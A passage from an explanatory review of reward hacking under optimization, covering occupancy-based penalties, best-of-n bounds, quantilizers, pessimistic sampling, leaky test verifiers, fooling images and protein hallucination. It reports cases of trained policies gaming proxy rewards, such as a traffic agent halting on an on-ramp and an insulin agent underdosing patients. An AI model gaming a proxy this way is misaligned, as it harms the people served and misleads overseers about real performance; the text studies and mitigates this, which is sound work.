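Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the point with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the agent decides how much insulin to give. V measures the risk to the patient's health, while U prioritizes the monetary cost of insulin. One policy they trained chose doses close to the base policy's, usually slightly lower. The small reductions added up, and blood sugar typically ended far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in occupancy detects this change, which a penalty on differences in dosing barely does.

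They also proved that this weakness is general. For any imperfect correlation between U and V, and for KL, chi-squared or any similar penalty on actions alone, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalized U but has a lower V than the base policy.

The two kinds of distance are the same for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the policy doesn't influence which prompt it gets. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the distances to differ once developers trained language models over multi-turn conversations or with tools, because earlier actions then affect later states.

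### A bound from the correlation between U and V

Laidlaw and colleagues call U a proxy if its correlation r with V is above zero over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for U has a lower average V than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, V is the negative of average commute time, and U is the average speed of the cars. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so U is a proxy. An agent optimized for U stops its car on the on-ramp forever, which keeps the highway moving fast and leaves the cars behind it stuck.

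The definition allows U and V to differ by any amount on behavior the base policy never produces, and by a great deal on behavior it rarely produces. For a learned proxy, r is at least 0.9 if the average squared error, measured on the base policy's behavior, is at most a tenth of the variance of V. A low error on the reward model's training data guarantees this correlation only if those data came from the base policy, so the two distances from the start of this section matter here too.

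The theorem turns the correlation into a lower limit on the change in V. With the gains in U and V measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² measured between occupancy measures, it is

gain in V ≥ (gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

To see why, measure U and V in standard deviations from their base averages, and write U as rV plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with V and has variance 1 − r². A search with a given χ² can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). If U rises by more than that, the rest must come from V.

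Suppose r is 0.9 and the search raises U by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the square-root term is 0.44, and V must rise by at least (1 − 0.44)/0.9, or 0.63 standard deviations. If χ² is 10, the term is 1.38, and the lower limit becomes −0.42. V may still have risen, but the theorem no longer rules out a fall. The theorem guarantees a rise only when χ² is below about 5.3. For it to guarantee a rise at a χ² of 10, r would have to be above 0.95.

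The bound also distinguishes the two policies with equal KL. For the policy that always gives A, it guarantees a gain in V of at least 0.55 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.00. For the policy that favors C, it allows a loss of up to 0.79, and the actual loss is 0.72. The bound can therefore be close to the actual change, even in an example that wasn't designed to make it close.

The lower limit doesn't apply if the new policy visits any state the base policy never visits, because χ² is then infinite. It can also be impossible to use. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where another policy would improve both U and V, but no policy gets the lower limit above zero. An agent that optimizes the lower limit there would avoid reward hacking, but it would have no guarantee of progress.

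### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these ideas on the traffic and insulin simulators, a pandemic simulator, a chatbot and a small grid world. In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown rules and U leaves out their political downsides. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and U also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. For the chatbot, a 70-million-parameter reward model supplies U, and an 8-billion-parameter one stands in for V.

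The table gives the median V over five training runs at the best penalty strength. Higher values are better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained directly on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
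| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing U without a penalty made V worse than under the base policy in all five environments, and about 25 times as bad in the traffic environment. With a chi-squared penalty on occupancy, V ended higher than under the base policy in all five.

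Outside the chatbot, most of the benefit came from measuring occupancy rather than using chi-squared. In the insulin simulator, a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, almost as good as chi-squared, while neither penalty on actions improved on the base policy. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on how often the policy visited each state gave the best result, −10.24.

For the chatbot, where actions and occupancy coincide, the difference between KL and chi-squared was small at the best setting but larger at others. Of the nine penalty strengths tested, chi-squared beat the base policy at five and KL did so at two. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o mini judged the trained models' answers against the base model's. The five models trained with KL at its best setting won between 12 and 54 percent of the time, while the chi-squared models won between 52 and 54 percent.

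These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each penalty strength by looking at V. A developer who could measure V that well would have less need for a proxy. The chatbot's V is also only a larger reward model, which Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on directly because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

### Planning for the worst V

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but consider every possible V that has correlation r with U. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of these. If u is the gain in U, their lower limit is

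gain in V ≥ r × u − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − u²),

again in standard deviations. They subtract u² because some of the movement went into raising U, and only the rest could have gone into raising the error. In the worked case with r = 0.9 and u = 1, the lower limit is 0.90 at a χ² of 1, compared with 0.63 before. At a χ² of 10 it is −0.41, which is almost no improvement. The better formula therefore helps mainly when the search has moved efficiently toward higher U.

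They compared their method with that of Laidlaw and colleagues in the same five environments. Average V was higher under the new method in the pandemic and insulin simulators and lower in the other three. In the pandemic simulator, V was −12.84 under the older method, below the base policy's −12.01, and −11.01 under the new one. So a chi-squared penalty on occupancy did not reliably prevent reward hacking when other researchers trained the agents.

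The new method's advantage was much larger in the worst case. In traffic, the worst V consistent with a correlation of 0.3 was about 19,600 standard deviations below the base policy for the older method and 268 below for the new one. The actual V was above the base policy for both, by 16.9 standard deviations for the older method and 12.7 for the new one. In all five environments, the new method's worst-case V was below the base policy and its actual V was above it. The guarantees are therefore far more pessimistic than the results, at least for the versions of V that these researchers chose.

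Part of the difficulty is that χ² depends on occupancy measures, which nobody can compute directly in a large environment. Both teams instead trained a second network to tell the new policy's behavior from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate the ratio of their occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues limited this network's influence and dropped the top and bottom 1 percent of values when estimating χ². That made training stable, but it also removed some of the extreme ratios that χ² is supposed to capture.

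Liu and colleagues found that the older method's traffic policy spent about 0.04 percent of its time in situations that the base policy apparently never reached. Training the second network more thoroughly roughly halved that share, and their own method brought it to zero. In the pandemic and insulin simulators, the network detected no such situations for any method, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed rare events.

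## Sampling from a base model and choosing the best

Best-of-n is the easiest search process to measure, because a short calculation gives an upper bound on how far it can move from the base distribution. The bound holds for any U, even one that is badly wrong. But it gives less protection than it seems to, because a moderate n is enough to find many of the errors in a typical reward model.

### What n draws can reach

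Best-of-n can return an output only if it appears among the n draws. If one draw produces that output with probability b, then n draws produce it at least once with probability at most nb. So best-of-n makes no output, or group of outputs, more than n times as likely as it was under the base model.

Suppose the base model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the output with the highest U. Best-of-1,000 then has at most a one-in-a-million chance of returning that output, and best-of-60,000 has at most about a 1-in-17,000 chance.

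Suppose all outputs are ranked by U and each has a position u between 0 and 1, with base draws spread evenly over that range. The highest of n draws then has density n × u^(n−1), which is the ratio of new to base probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs, which equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, credit Ahmad Beirami and colleagues and Youssef Mroueh with proving that this is an upper limit. Ties in U make the true KL divergence smaller. The same density gives a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is about n/2 for large n.

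| n | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Highest chance of returning a one-in-a-billion output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1 in 250 million |
| 64 | 3.2 | 31 | 1 in 16 million |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 499 | 1 in 1 million |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 4,095 | 1 in 122,000 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 29,999 | 1 in 17,000 |

The policies that exploited heavy-tailed error with almost no increase in KL divergence used outputs whose combined probability under the base model was as low as 10⁻¹⁸. Best-of-60,000 sampling would return one of those outputs at most once in 17 trillion runs.

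But many errors are far more common than that. If one answer in a thousand contains a mistake that the reward model scores highly, a pool of 1,000 draws has a 63 percent chance of including at least one. Chi-squared also grows in proportion to n, so the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues derived from the correlation between U and V soon runs out. With a correlation of 0.9 and a normally distributed U, their formula guarantees a rise in average V only until n is somewhere in the fifties.

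### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a search that has such a cap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates the proposal with the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market, where nothing in its objective stops it from crashing the market in the process.

A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution by U, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 0.1, a practical version draws many samples from the base distribution and chooses at random among the best tenth.

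The safety argument takes two steps. Let c(y) be the harm done by output y, which U may ignore completely, and assume it is never negative. Outputs in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and all others drop to zero, so no output's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q. Multiplying each probability by c(y) and adding up gives

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

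Suppose a human trader's methods cause a crash costing $10 billion once in 10 million trading days, an average of $1,000 a day. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that picks among this trader's methods causes at most $10,000 of expected harm a day. This limit holds even if nobody knows which trades are dangerous or how U scores them.

No other policy with this guarantee achieves a higher average U than the quantilizer. To keep expected harm to at most 1/q times the base level for every possible c, a policy must give each output at most 1/q times its base probability, since c could be zero everywhere except at that output. Under that limit, a policy maximizes average U by giving the highest-ranked outputs as much probability as allowed, moving down the ranking until none is left, which gives the quantilizer. Best-of-n satisfies the same harm bound with n in place of 1/q, but it puts some of its probability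 on outputs below the top 1/n.

The protection depends almost entirely on the base distribution, whose expected harm has to be small enough to remain acceptable when multiplied by 1/q. A careful human's actions might meet this condition, but a model that writes dangerous code in 5 percent of its answers gets no useful protection at q = 0.1. If developers use a learned imitation of human behavior, the imitation has to be accurate about rare harmful acts, which have the least data.

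The 1/q bound also depends on harm never being negative. Suppose 1 percent of actions do 100 units of good, 1 percent do 100 units of harm, and the rest do nothing. The average harm under the base distribution is zero, so the bound would also be zero. But if U ranks the harmful actions at the top and the good ones at the bottom, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does 10 units of harm on average. Actions with large good or bad effects are common in any open-ended job.

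The bound applies to a single choice, so an agent that quantilizes each of ten successive steps at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of steps 10 billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole ten-step plans at the same q limits the factor to 10, but the agent must be able to sample whole plans from the base distribution.

In the earlier example with three answers, U ranks C first and A second, and together they make up 51 percent of the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.51 returns C about 4 percent of the time and A otherwise, for an average V of 0.88, which is higher than best-of-n's peak of 0.84. But average V falls below that of a single draw once q is under about 6 percent, and at q = 0.02 the quantilizer always returns C, the worst answer. It still multiplies C's probability by no more than 50, but C started at 2 percent, so that limit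 lets it reach 100 percent.

### Coverage and the cost of more draws

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how much V a search can lose when U has a known average error. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between U and V over the base model's answers to a prompt. Best-of-n multiplies no answer's probability by more than n. It therefore multiplies the average squared error by at most n, so its average error is at most ε√n. If V ranges from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.02, this bound is 0.2 at n = 100 and 1, the whole range, at n = 2,500.

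The actual loss could be much smaller than this, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently large n, there is a problem where best-of-n falls short of a good policy by ε√n, up to logarithmic factors. In their construction, the errors occur on answers so rare that a small sample usually misses them.

A search can't avoid error just by drawing fewer samples, because it also has to find good answers. How hard they are to find depends on the coverage coefficient, C. To compute C, divide the probability of each answer under the good policy the search is trying to match by its probability under the base model, then average this ratio over answers drawn from the good policy. C equals the chi-squared divergence plus 1. If the good policy gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base model, then C is 4 when the base model is right a quarter of the time and 100 when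 it is right once in a hundred attempts.

Regret is the difference in average V between the good policy and the search. Huang and colleagues prove that for any search method and any C from 16 up to the largest possible, some V and U make regret at least ¼ × √(C × ε²). More computing power doesn't help, since U lacks the necessary information. For example, at C = 100 and ε = 0.02, U could be off by 0.2 on 1 percent of the base model's answers without raising ε. If the search needs to tell those answers apart, U gives it no information for doing so.

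The upper limit on regret for best-of-n has two parts: one proportional to C/n, which shrinks as more draws make a good answer more likely to appear, and one equal to ε√n, which grows with n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is lowest when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), or roughly 300 in this example. The limit is then about (C × ε²)^(1/3), or 0.34, compared with 0.20 for an ideal method. A better reward model also helps best-of-n less than it helps the ideal method. Cutting ε to an eighth cuts the ideal method's regret to an eighth but best-of-n's only to a quarter.

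Tasks whose answers are simply right or wrong are an exception. A good policy for these tasks can treat all the right answers alike, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the ideal. Most experiments on the subject use such tasks.

### Grade-school mathematics with 8,192 draws

One such task is GSM8K, a set of short grade-school math word problems. Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers to each test problem and repeatedly drew subsets of them. V was 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and U came from one of four reward models. With the smallest of these, OASST, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while average U kept rising.

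The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model at n = 8,192. ArmoRM is the largest reward model. The "pessimistic" columns show results for an alternative method with the same number of draws.

| Base model | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, pessimistic | ArmoRM, best-of-n | ArmoRM, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
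| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With OASST, choosing the best of 8,192 answers was worse than taking the first one for all four base models. The KL from the base model was at most 8 nats in every cell of the table, so the reward model accounted for the entire difference between losing 12 percent and gaining 64 percent. The largest harmless n can therefore differ greatly from one U to another.

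The pessimistic method aims to sample from a fixed target distribution instead of taking the answer with the highest U. It multiplies each answer's base probability by a weight of (U − λ)/β, or zero where U is below λ, and sets the cutoff λ so that the resulting probabilities add up to 1. Developers choose β, and a larger β keeps the result closer to the base model. The method estimates λ from n draws, then accepts each draw in turn with a probability proportional to its weight and returns the first one it accepts.

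Extra draws bring the output closer to the target without changing the target. In the three-answer example, β = 0.05 gives a λ of about 0.52, and the method returns A 95 percent of the time and C 5 percent, for an average V of 0.88. This remains true at a million draws, when best-of-n would return C every time. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, the method's regret matches their lower bound up to a constant factor.

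The right β depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know, and the results in the table use the best β found for each case. Performance can also decline somewhat as n grows if it starts out better than the guarantee. When U is good, the pessimistic method improves performance less than plain best-of-n does. Mistral-7B with ArmoRM gained 64 percent from plain best-of-n and 53 percent from the pessimistic method.

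### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that the pessimistic method is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They instead lower the U of individual answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model. To find these, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from U and then choose the answer with the highest result, as usual.

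They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and OASST, using up to 512 draws. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | U alone: peak | U alone: n = 512 | U minus penalty: peak | U minus penalty: n = 512 | Penalty alone: n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

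Choosing the best of 512 samples, a KL divergence of about 5.2 nats from the base model, was enough to eliminate nine-tenths of the peak accuracy on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

In one GSM8K case, OASST ranked a long, methodical but wrong solution near the top of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short correct solution from 976th to first. The wrong solution also ignored the required answer format, which typical answers follow, so this may explain part of the penalty's benefit. A predictor trained on random features instead of the reward model's own reached only 74.9 percent on GSM8K at n = 512, so the choice of features matters.

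As the last column shows, ignoring the reward model's score U and choosing the most familiar-looking answer gave better results at n = 512 on both harder benchmarks than combining the two. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor of familiarity only on GSM8K answers, so it was outside its training data too, but it failed less badly than U did.

### Where the decline begins

Developers who want to stop before V falls need to know where it peaks. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, model each selection as a comparison between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one draw to two improves accuracy if a right answer usually outscores a wrong one. At very large n, the selected answer comes from whichever group has the thicker upper tail of scores. If right answers usually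 outscore wrong ones but the wrong answers have the thicker tail, accuracy can rise to a peak and then fall toward zero. A heavy tail in U is not a problem by itself if it comes from the right answers.

If both groups have normally distributed scores, the highest of n is roughly the group's mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 ln n). When right answers have the higher mean but wrong ones vary more, the two maxima meet at about

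n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose the mean scores of right and wrong answers differ by 1, and the right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 draws. With a standard deviation of 1.25, it comes at about 3,000. A small change in this spread therefore moves the crossover by a factor of hundreds, which helps explain why published peaks differ so much.

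Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger variance, a pattern that eventually makes accuracy decline as n grows. They also tested a rule for stopping early that needs no labeled answers. It fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores seen so far, assumes the higher one represents the right answers, and stops once n passes the estimated crossover. With a reward model that was especially prone to this decline, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n on the cases where accuracy declined, but it gained no accuracy on the others. It also fails if the higher-scoring group isn't the right answers.

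*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* starts from measured values of V instead. Its tuning method, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers scored on both U and V and solves for the setting at which average V stops rising, which for best-of-n is a value of n. Someone has to produce the V scores, though they can come from a judge too expensive for everyday use.

HedgeTune can also tune two gentler searches. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λU), so a λ of zero returns an ordinary base sample and a very large λ returns the highest-scoring answer. Best-of-Poisson sets the number of draws each time to one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution. Its trade-off between average U and KL is within 0.007 nats of the best that any policy could achieve.

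The researchers tested the methods on 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, with a reward model trained on human preferences as V and much smaller models as U. In some runs V rose and then fell, and soft best-of-n with a tuned λ kept V at its peak. In others U conflicted with V from the start, and the best setting was to sample from the base model without selection. In a separate simulation, U was wrong only about the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers to one prompt. From about n = 50, tuned soft selection gave an average V about 10 percent higher than plain best-of-n. This is unsurprising, since even 14 draws are more likely than not to include an answer from the top 5 percent.

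Aminian and colleagues also find that soft selection helps most when the reward model is poor. The evidence from robotics is less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidate actions for models that control robots from camera images and instructions. When the system's model of the robot's movements was wrong, moderate softening worked better than always taking the top-scoring action. But no setting was best on both measures for every type of error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

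### Tests that only pass or fail

Many searches use a verifier that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a set of tests for a computer program. If the search picks at random among the accepted answers, more draws can't push it toward ever more extreme scores, because there are only two. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a single problem:

accuracy = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

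Here s is the share of draws that pass, and precision is the share of passing answers that are right. Suppose a model is right 10 percent of the time, and the tests pass 95 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. Then s is 14 percent and precision is 68 percent. Accuracy reaches 62 percent with 16 draws and levels off at 68 percent without ever falling. In the limit, this search is a quantilizer whose q is the pass rate, so no answer becomes more than about seven times as likely as it was in a single draw.

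But the ceiling can be very low on hard problems. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argues that a developer can't just keep generating programs until one is correct, because ordinary tests also pass some incorrect ones. Suppose the tests pass every right answer and one wrong answer in a thousand. If the model is right 10 percent of the time, about 99 percent of the answers that pass are correct. If it is right once in 10,000 attempts, only about 9 percent are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in real data. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed and found a higher share of false passes on problems that had needed more draws to produce a pass.

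More capable models make this worse. Iyengar used published results to compare 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, under the original tests and a more thorough set. The original tests had passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. A test suite that was adequate for one base model may therefore be a poor U for its successor, even if n stays the same.

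Asking several judges doesn't reliably fix the problem, because their mistakes overlap. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges, and taking the majority of nine judgments instead of using one barely changed accuracy. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points at n = 64.

Majority voting has a similar limit. With 10,000 samples per MATH problem from an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, at least one sample was right for 98 percent of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43 percent. Drawing more samples did not make the majority vote more accurate.

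## Gradient ascent on the input itself

Best-of-n cannot make an output more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. Gradient ascent on an input has no such limit, because it doesn't draw candidates from the base model. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) describes gradient ascent as a common way to search for better designs with a learned U in fields such as protein engineering and materials discovery.

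Gradient ascent can end far from its starting input, even though it is called a local search because each step depends only on the slope of U at the current point. A thousand small steps in a consistent direction add up to a large distance, and the plain method has no term that penalizes unlikely inputs.

### How tiny changes add up

U can also change a great deal while the input barely moves. Suppose U is a linear score that multiplies each of the input's d coordinates by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. A search that follows the gradient moves each coordinate by a small amount ε in the direction that raises U. Each move adds ε, so U rises by ε × d.

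Random variation changes U much less, because most of the contributions cancel. If the coordinates of ordinary inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, U has a standard deviation of √d. The search therefore raises U by ε√d standard deviations. A 256 by 256 pixel color image has 196,608 coordinates, so √d is about 443.

| Change in each coordinate (standard deviations) | Rise in U (standard deviations) | Random draws for an even chance of an equal rise |
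|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2.2 | 52 |
| 0.01 | 4.4 | 150,000 |
| 0.02 | 8.9 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.05 | 22 | 2 × 10¹⁰⁸ |

A person would probably not notice a change of 0.01. If V is whether the picture shows a lion, V stays the same while U rises to a level that random sampling would need about 150,000 draws to reach.

These numbers are just an illustration, because pixels in real photographs are correlated and real networks are only roughly linear. But the mechanism seems to matter in practice. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, cite a study in which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues traced large regions of high confidence in some image classifiers to this combination of near-linear behavior and many dimensions.

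### Fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that two classifiers would label with high confidence. One classified handwritten digits and misclassified less than 1 percent of its test images. The other, AlexNet, was trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort them into 1,000 classes, and its top prediction was correct about 57 percent of the time. U was the classifier's confidence that an image belonged to a given class, and V was, in effect, whether a person would recognize the object.

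Two of their searches were evolutionary. The program kept the best image so far for each class, randomly altered one, and kept the altered version for any class where it scored higher. The first altered pixel values separately, starting from random noise. The second altered a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns. They also ran gradient ascent on the pixels, starting from the average training image plus a little noise.

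| Classifier | Search | Confidence reached |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Evolution, separate pixels | Median 99.99% by 200 generations |
| Digits | Evolution, patterns | Median 99.99% by 200 generations |
| Photographs | Evolution, separate pixels | Median 21.59% after 20,000 generations |
| Photographs | Evolution, patterns | Median 88.11% after 5,000 generations |
| Photographs | Gradient ascent on pixels | Run until 99.99% |

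All three methods produced mostly unrecognizable images. The pattern images often had a few features that distinguish a class from the others, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, but not the object itself.

With the photograph classifier, evolving separate pixels reached 99 percent confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes, while gradient ascent, which also changes individual pixels, could reach 99.99 percent. A gradient gives a useful direction for every pixel at once, which random mutation doesn't. But evolving patterns worked well without gradients, so a search doesn't need them to fool a classifier.

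The pattern method could also produce good images. On the website Picbreeder, people had used it to breed pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and the results included recognizable objects that AlexNet often labeled much as their makers had. The method produced fooling images when pictures were selected by the classifier's confidence instead of by people.

The researchers' leading explanation is that a classifier divides the space of all possible images among its classes. The region it assigns to starfish can be far larger than the part that contains photographs of starfish. An image in that region, far from the boundary with any other class, can get high confidence without resembling the training images.

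Adding the fooling images to the training data under their own label did not fix the digit classifier. After 15 rounds of retraining, evolution still found unrecognizable images that the classifier labeled with 99.99 percent confidence. For the photograph classifier, one round of retraining reduced the median confidence for new pattern images from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder pictures in the fooling class. It had learned to detect images made by the pattern method, which would offer little protection against a search that produced a different kind of image.

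Averaging the confidence of three different networks helped only partly. Evolution still found images classified with at least 90 percent confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

Researchers later found similar failures in networks that predict protein shapes. A search for high-reward text gave a much milder result.

### Searching for text with a high reward

A token can't be changed slightly, so a search over text has to replace whole tokens. Kwa and colleagues used gradients to find replacements that might raise U. Their main reward model was Starling 7B-alpha, which has about 7 billion parameters.

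They first measured its scores on text that no search had optimized. On 16,000 passages from the chat model Llama 2 7B-chat, each up to 133 tokens long, the scores were roughly normally distributed. On 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the upper tail was harder to classify, and because of one outlier, a heavy tail couldn't be ruled out.

They then ran the guided search for 1,000 rounds on sequences of 133 tokens. The best text it found had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under the chat model, or one chance in 10⁵⁸². Best-of-n could never find such a text in practice. Yet its reward was only 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for the chat model. (The paper prints this average without the minus sign, but its arithmetic requires one.)

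If the text is worthless, as it probably is, a gain of 2.57 points is still a substantial error. On the usual scale for reward models, it corresponds to a predicted 93 percent chance that people would prefer this text to an average answer. But catastrophic Goodhart requires rare outputs with enormous rewards, and this text has only a moderate reward even though it is extremely far from the starting data.

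Suppose a model behaves like the chat model 99 percent of the time and produces the optimized text the other 1 percent. Its KL from the chat model is 13.35 nats, but its average reward is only 0.026 higher. Kwa and colleagues note that a model with the same KL would gain far more by giving only the top 1 in 630,000 of the chat model's answers by reward. A model that always produced the optimized text would have a KL of about 1,340 nats. Under a KL penalty, it would score better than the chat model only if the penalty were below about 0.002 points per nat.

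The search therefore moved far from the data it started with, but training under an ordinary KL penalty gives a model little incentive to produce the text the search found. The penalty would not protect someone who used the search's output directly.

The evidence comes from only one reward model and one search method, which covered a tiny share of possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues say that stronger optimization might find rewards high enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart.

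### Designs that fool the scorer

Engineers often use the search's output directly. They train U on a fixed set of tested designs, optimize a new design against it, and build the result. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* uses the term "objective hacking" for a search that exploits U's errors outside that set.

Protein designers can test the results of this kind of search in the laboratory. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and networks such as AlphaFold2 predict the shape from the sequence and give a confidence score. Designers can also work in reverse and search for a sequence whose shape the network predicts with high confidence, a method they call hallucination. Here U is mainly the network's confidence, and V is whether the real protein folds and works as intended.

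Amino acids are discrete, like tokens, but designers can search over continuous values instead. *TorchCraft* (2026) represents a sequence as a table of adjustable scores, one for each amino acid at each position. The method adjusts these scores using gradients computed through a frozen predictor, and gradually moves to a single amino acid at each position.

In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) searched by random changes instead of gradients, starting from random sequences and using AlphaFold2 to score proteins made of several identical chains. They had bacteria produce 150 high-scoring designs. Almost none were soluble in significant amounts, and none of the few marginally soluble ones had both the expected number of chains and the expected structural signature. A second predictor gave low confidence scores to most of the sequences. The researchers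 suspected that the search had overfitted to AlphaFold2, and compared the sequences to the unrealistic images that result from optimizing inputs to image classifiers.

But the predicted shapes were often good. Wicky and colleagues kept them and replaced the amino acids using ProteinMPNN, a network that generates sequences for a given shape. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 71 were produced at high levels and at least 21 had the correct number of chains. Seven crystal structures differed from the designs by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The new sequences had also faced much less selection, because the researchers checked a few dozen per shape with AlphaFold2, compared with hundreds of evaluations in the original search.

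*AlphaDesign* (Jendrusch, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness with an evolutionary search. The raw sequences contained too many large, water-avoiding amino acids. Redesigning them with a generative model raised predicted solubility for 98.6 percent of the single-chain proteins. In living cells, 17 of 88 redesigned inhibitors of a bacterial toxin were active.

### When gradient ascent works

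BindCraft uses gradient ascent to design proteins that attach to a chosen target. *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas, 2025) reports laboratory success rates between 10 and 100 percent. In the first test, seven of nine designs attached to PD-L1, a protein involved in controlling immune responses, according to the developers' account in *Behind the Paper*.

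*Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes BindCraft, which starts from a random sequence and follows gradients through a version of AlphaFold2 trained on protein complexes. A second network then rewrites the positions that don't touch the target, to improve solubility. Finally, BindCraft checks each design with a version of AlphaFold2 that was not trained on complexes, and applies further filters.

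The rewriting doesn't change the positions that touch the target, so those still come from gradient ascent. A search that starts from a random sequence and climbs a learned U can evidently find a binding surface that works. The success rates are for the whole procedure, though. *Discontinuous Epitope Fragments as Sufficient Target Templates for Efficient Binder Design* (2025) reports that the raw designs are often hard to develop into usable proteins, which is why BindCraft needs the later stages.

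Results also vary by task. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* tested the unmodified program on much shorter chains. BindCraft produced binders for the cancer-related protein MDM2 and for one of two sites on the protein WDR5. The peptides designed for PD-L1 and its partner PD-1 showed no detectable binding, even though longer designs had bound PD-L1 readily.

Computer benchmarks are weaker evidence than these tests. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* reports that hallucination has so far outperformed generative models at designing binders, but says this may be because the same predictor often serves as both the search's objective and the filter that decides which designs count as successes. In that case, part of the measured success reflects high U rather than better proteins.

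### How far from the data a design still works

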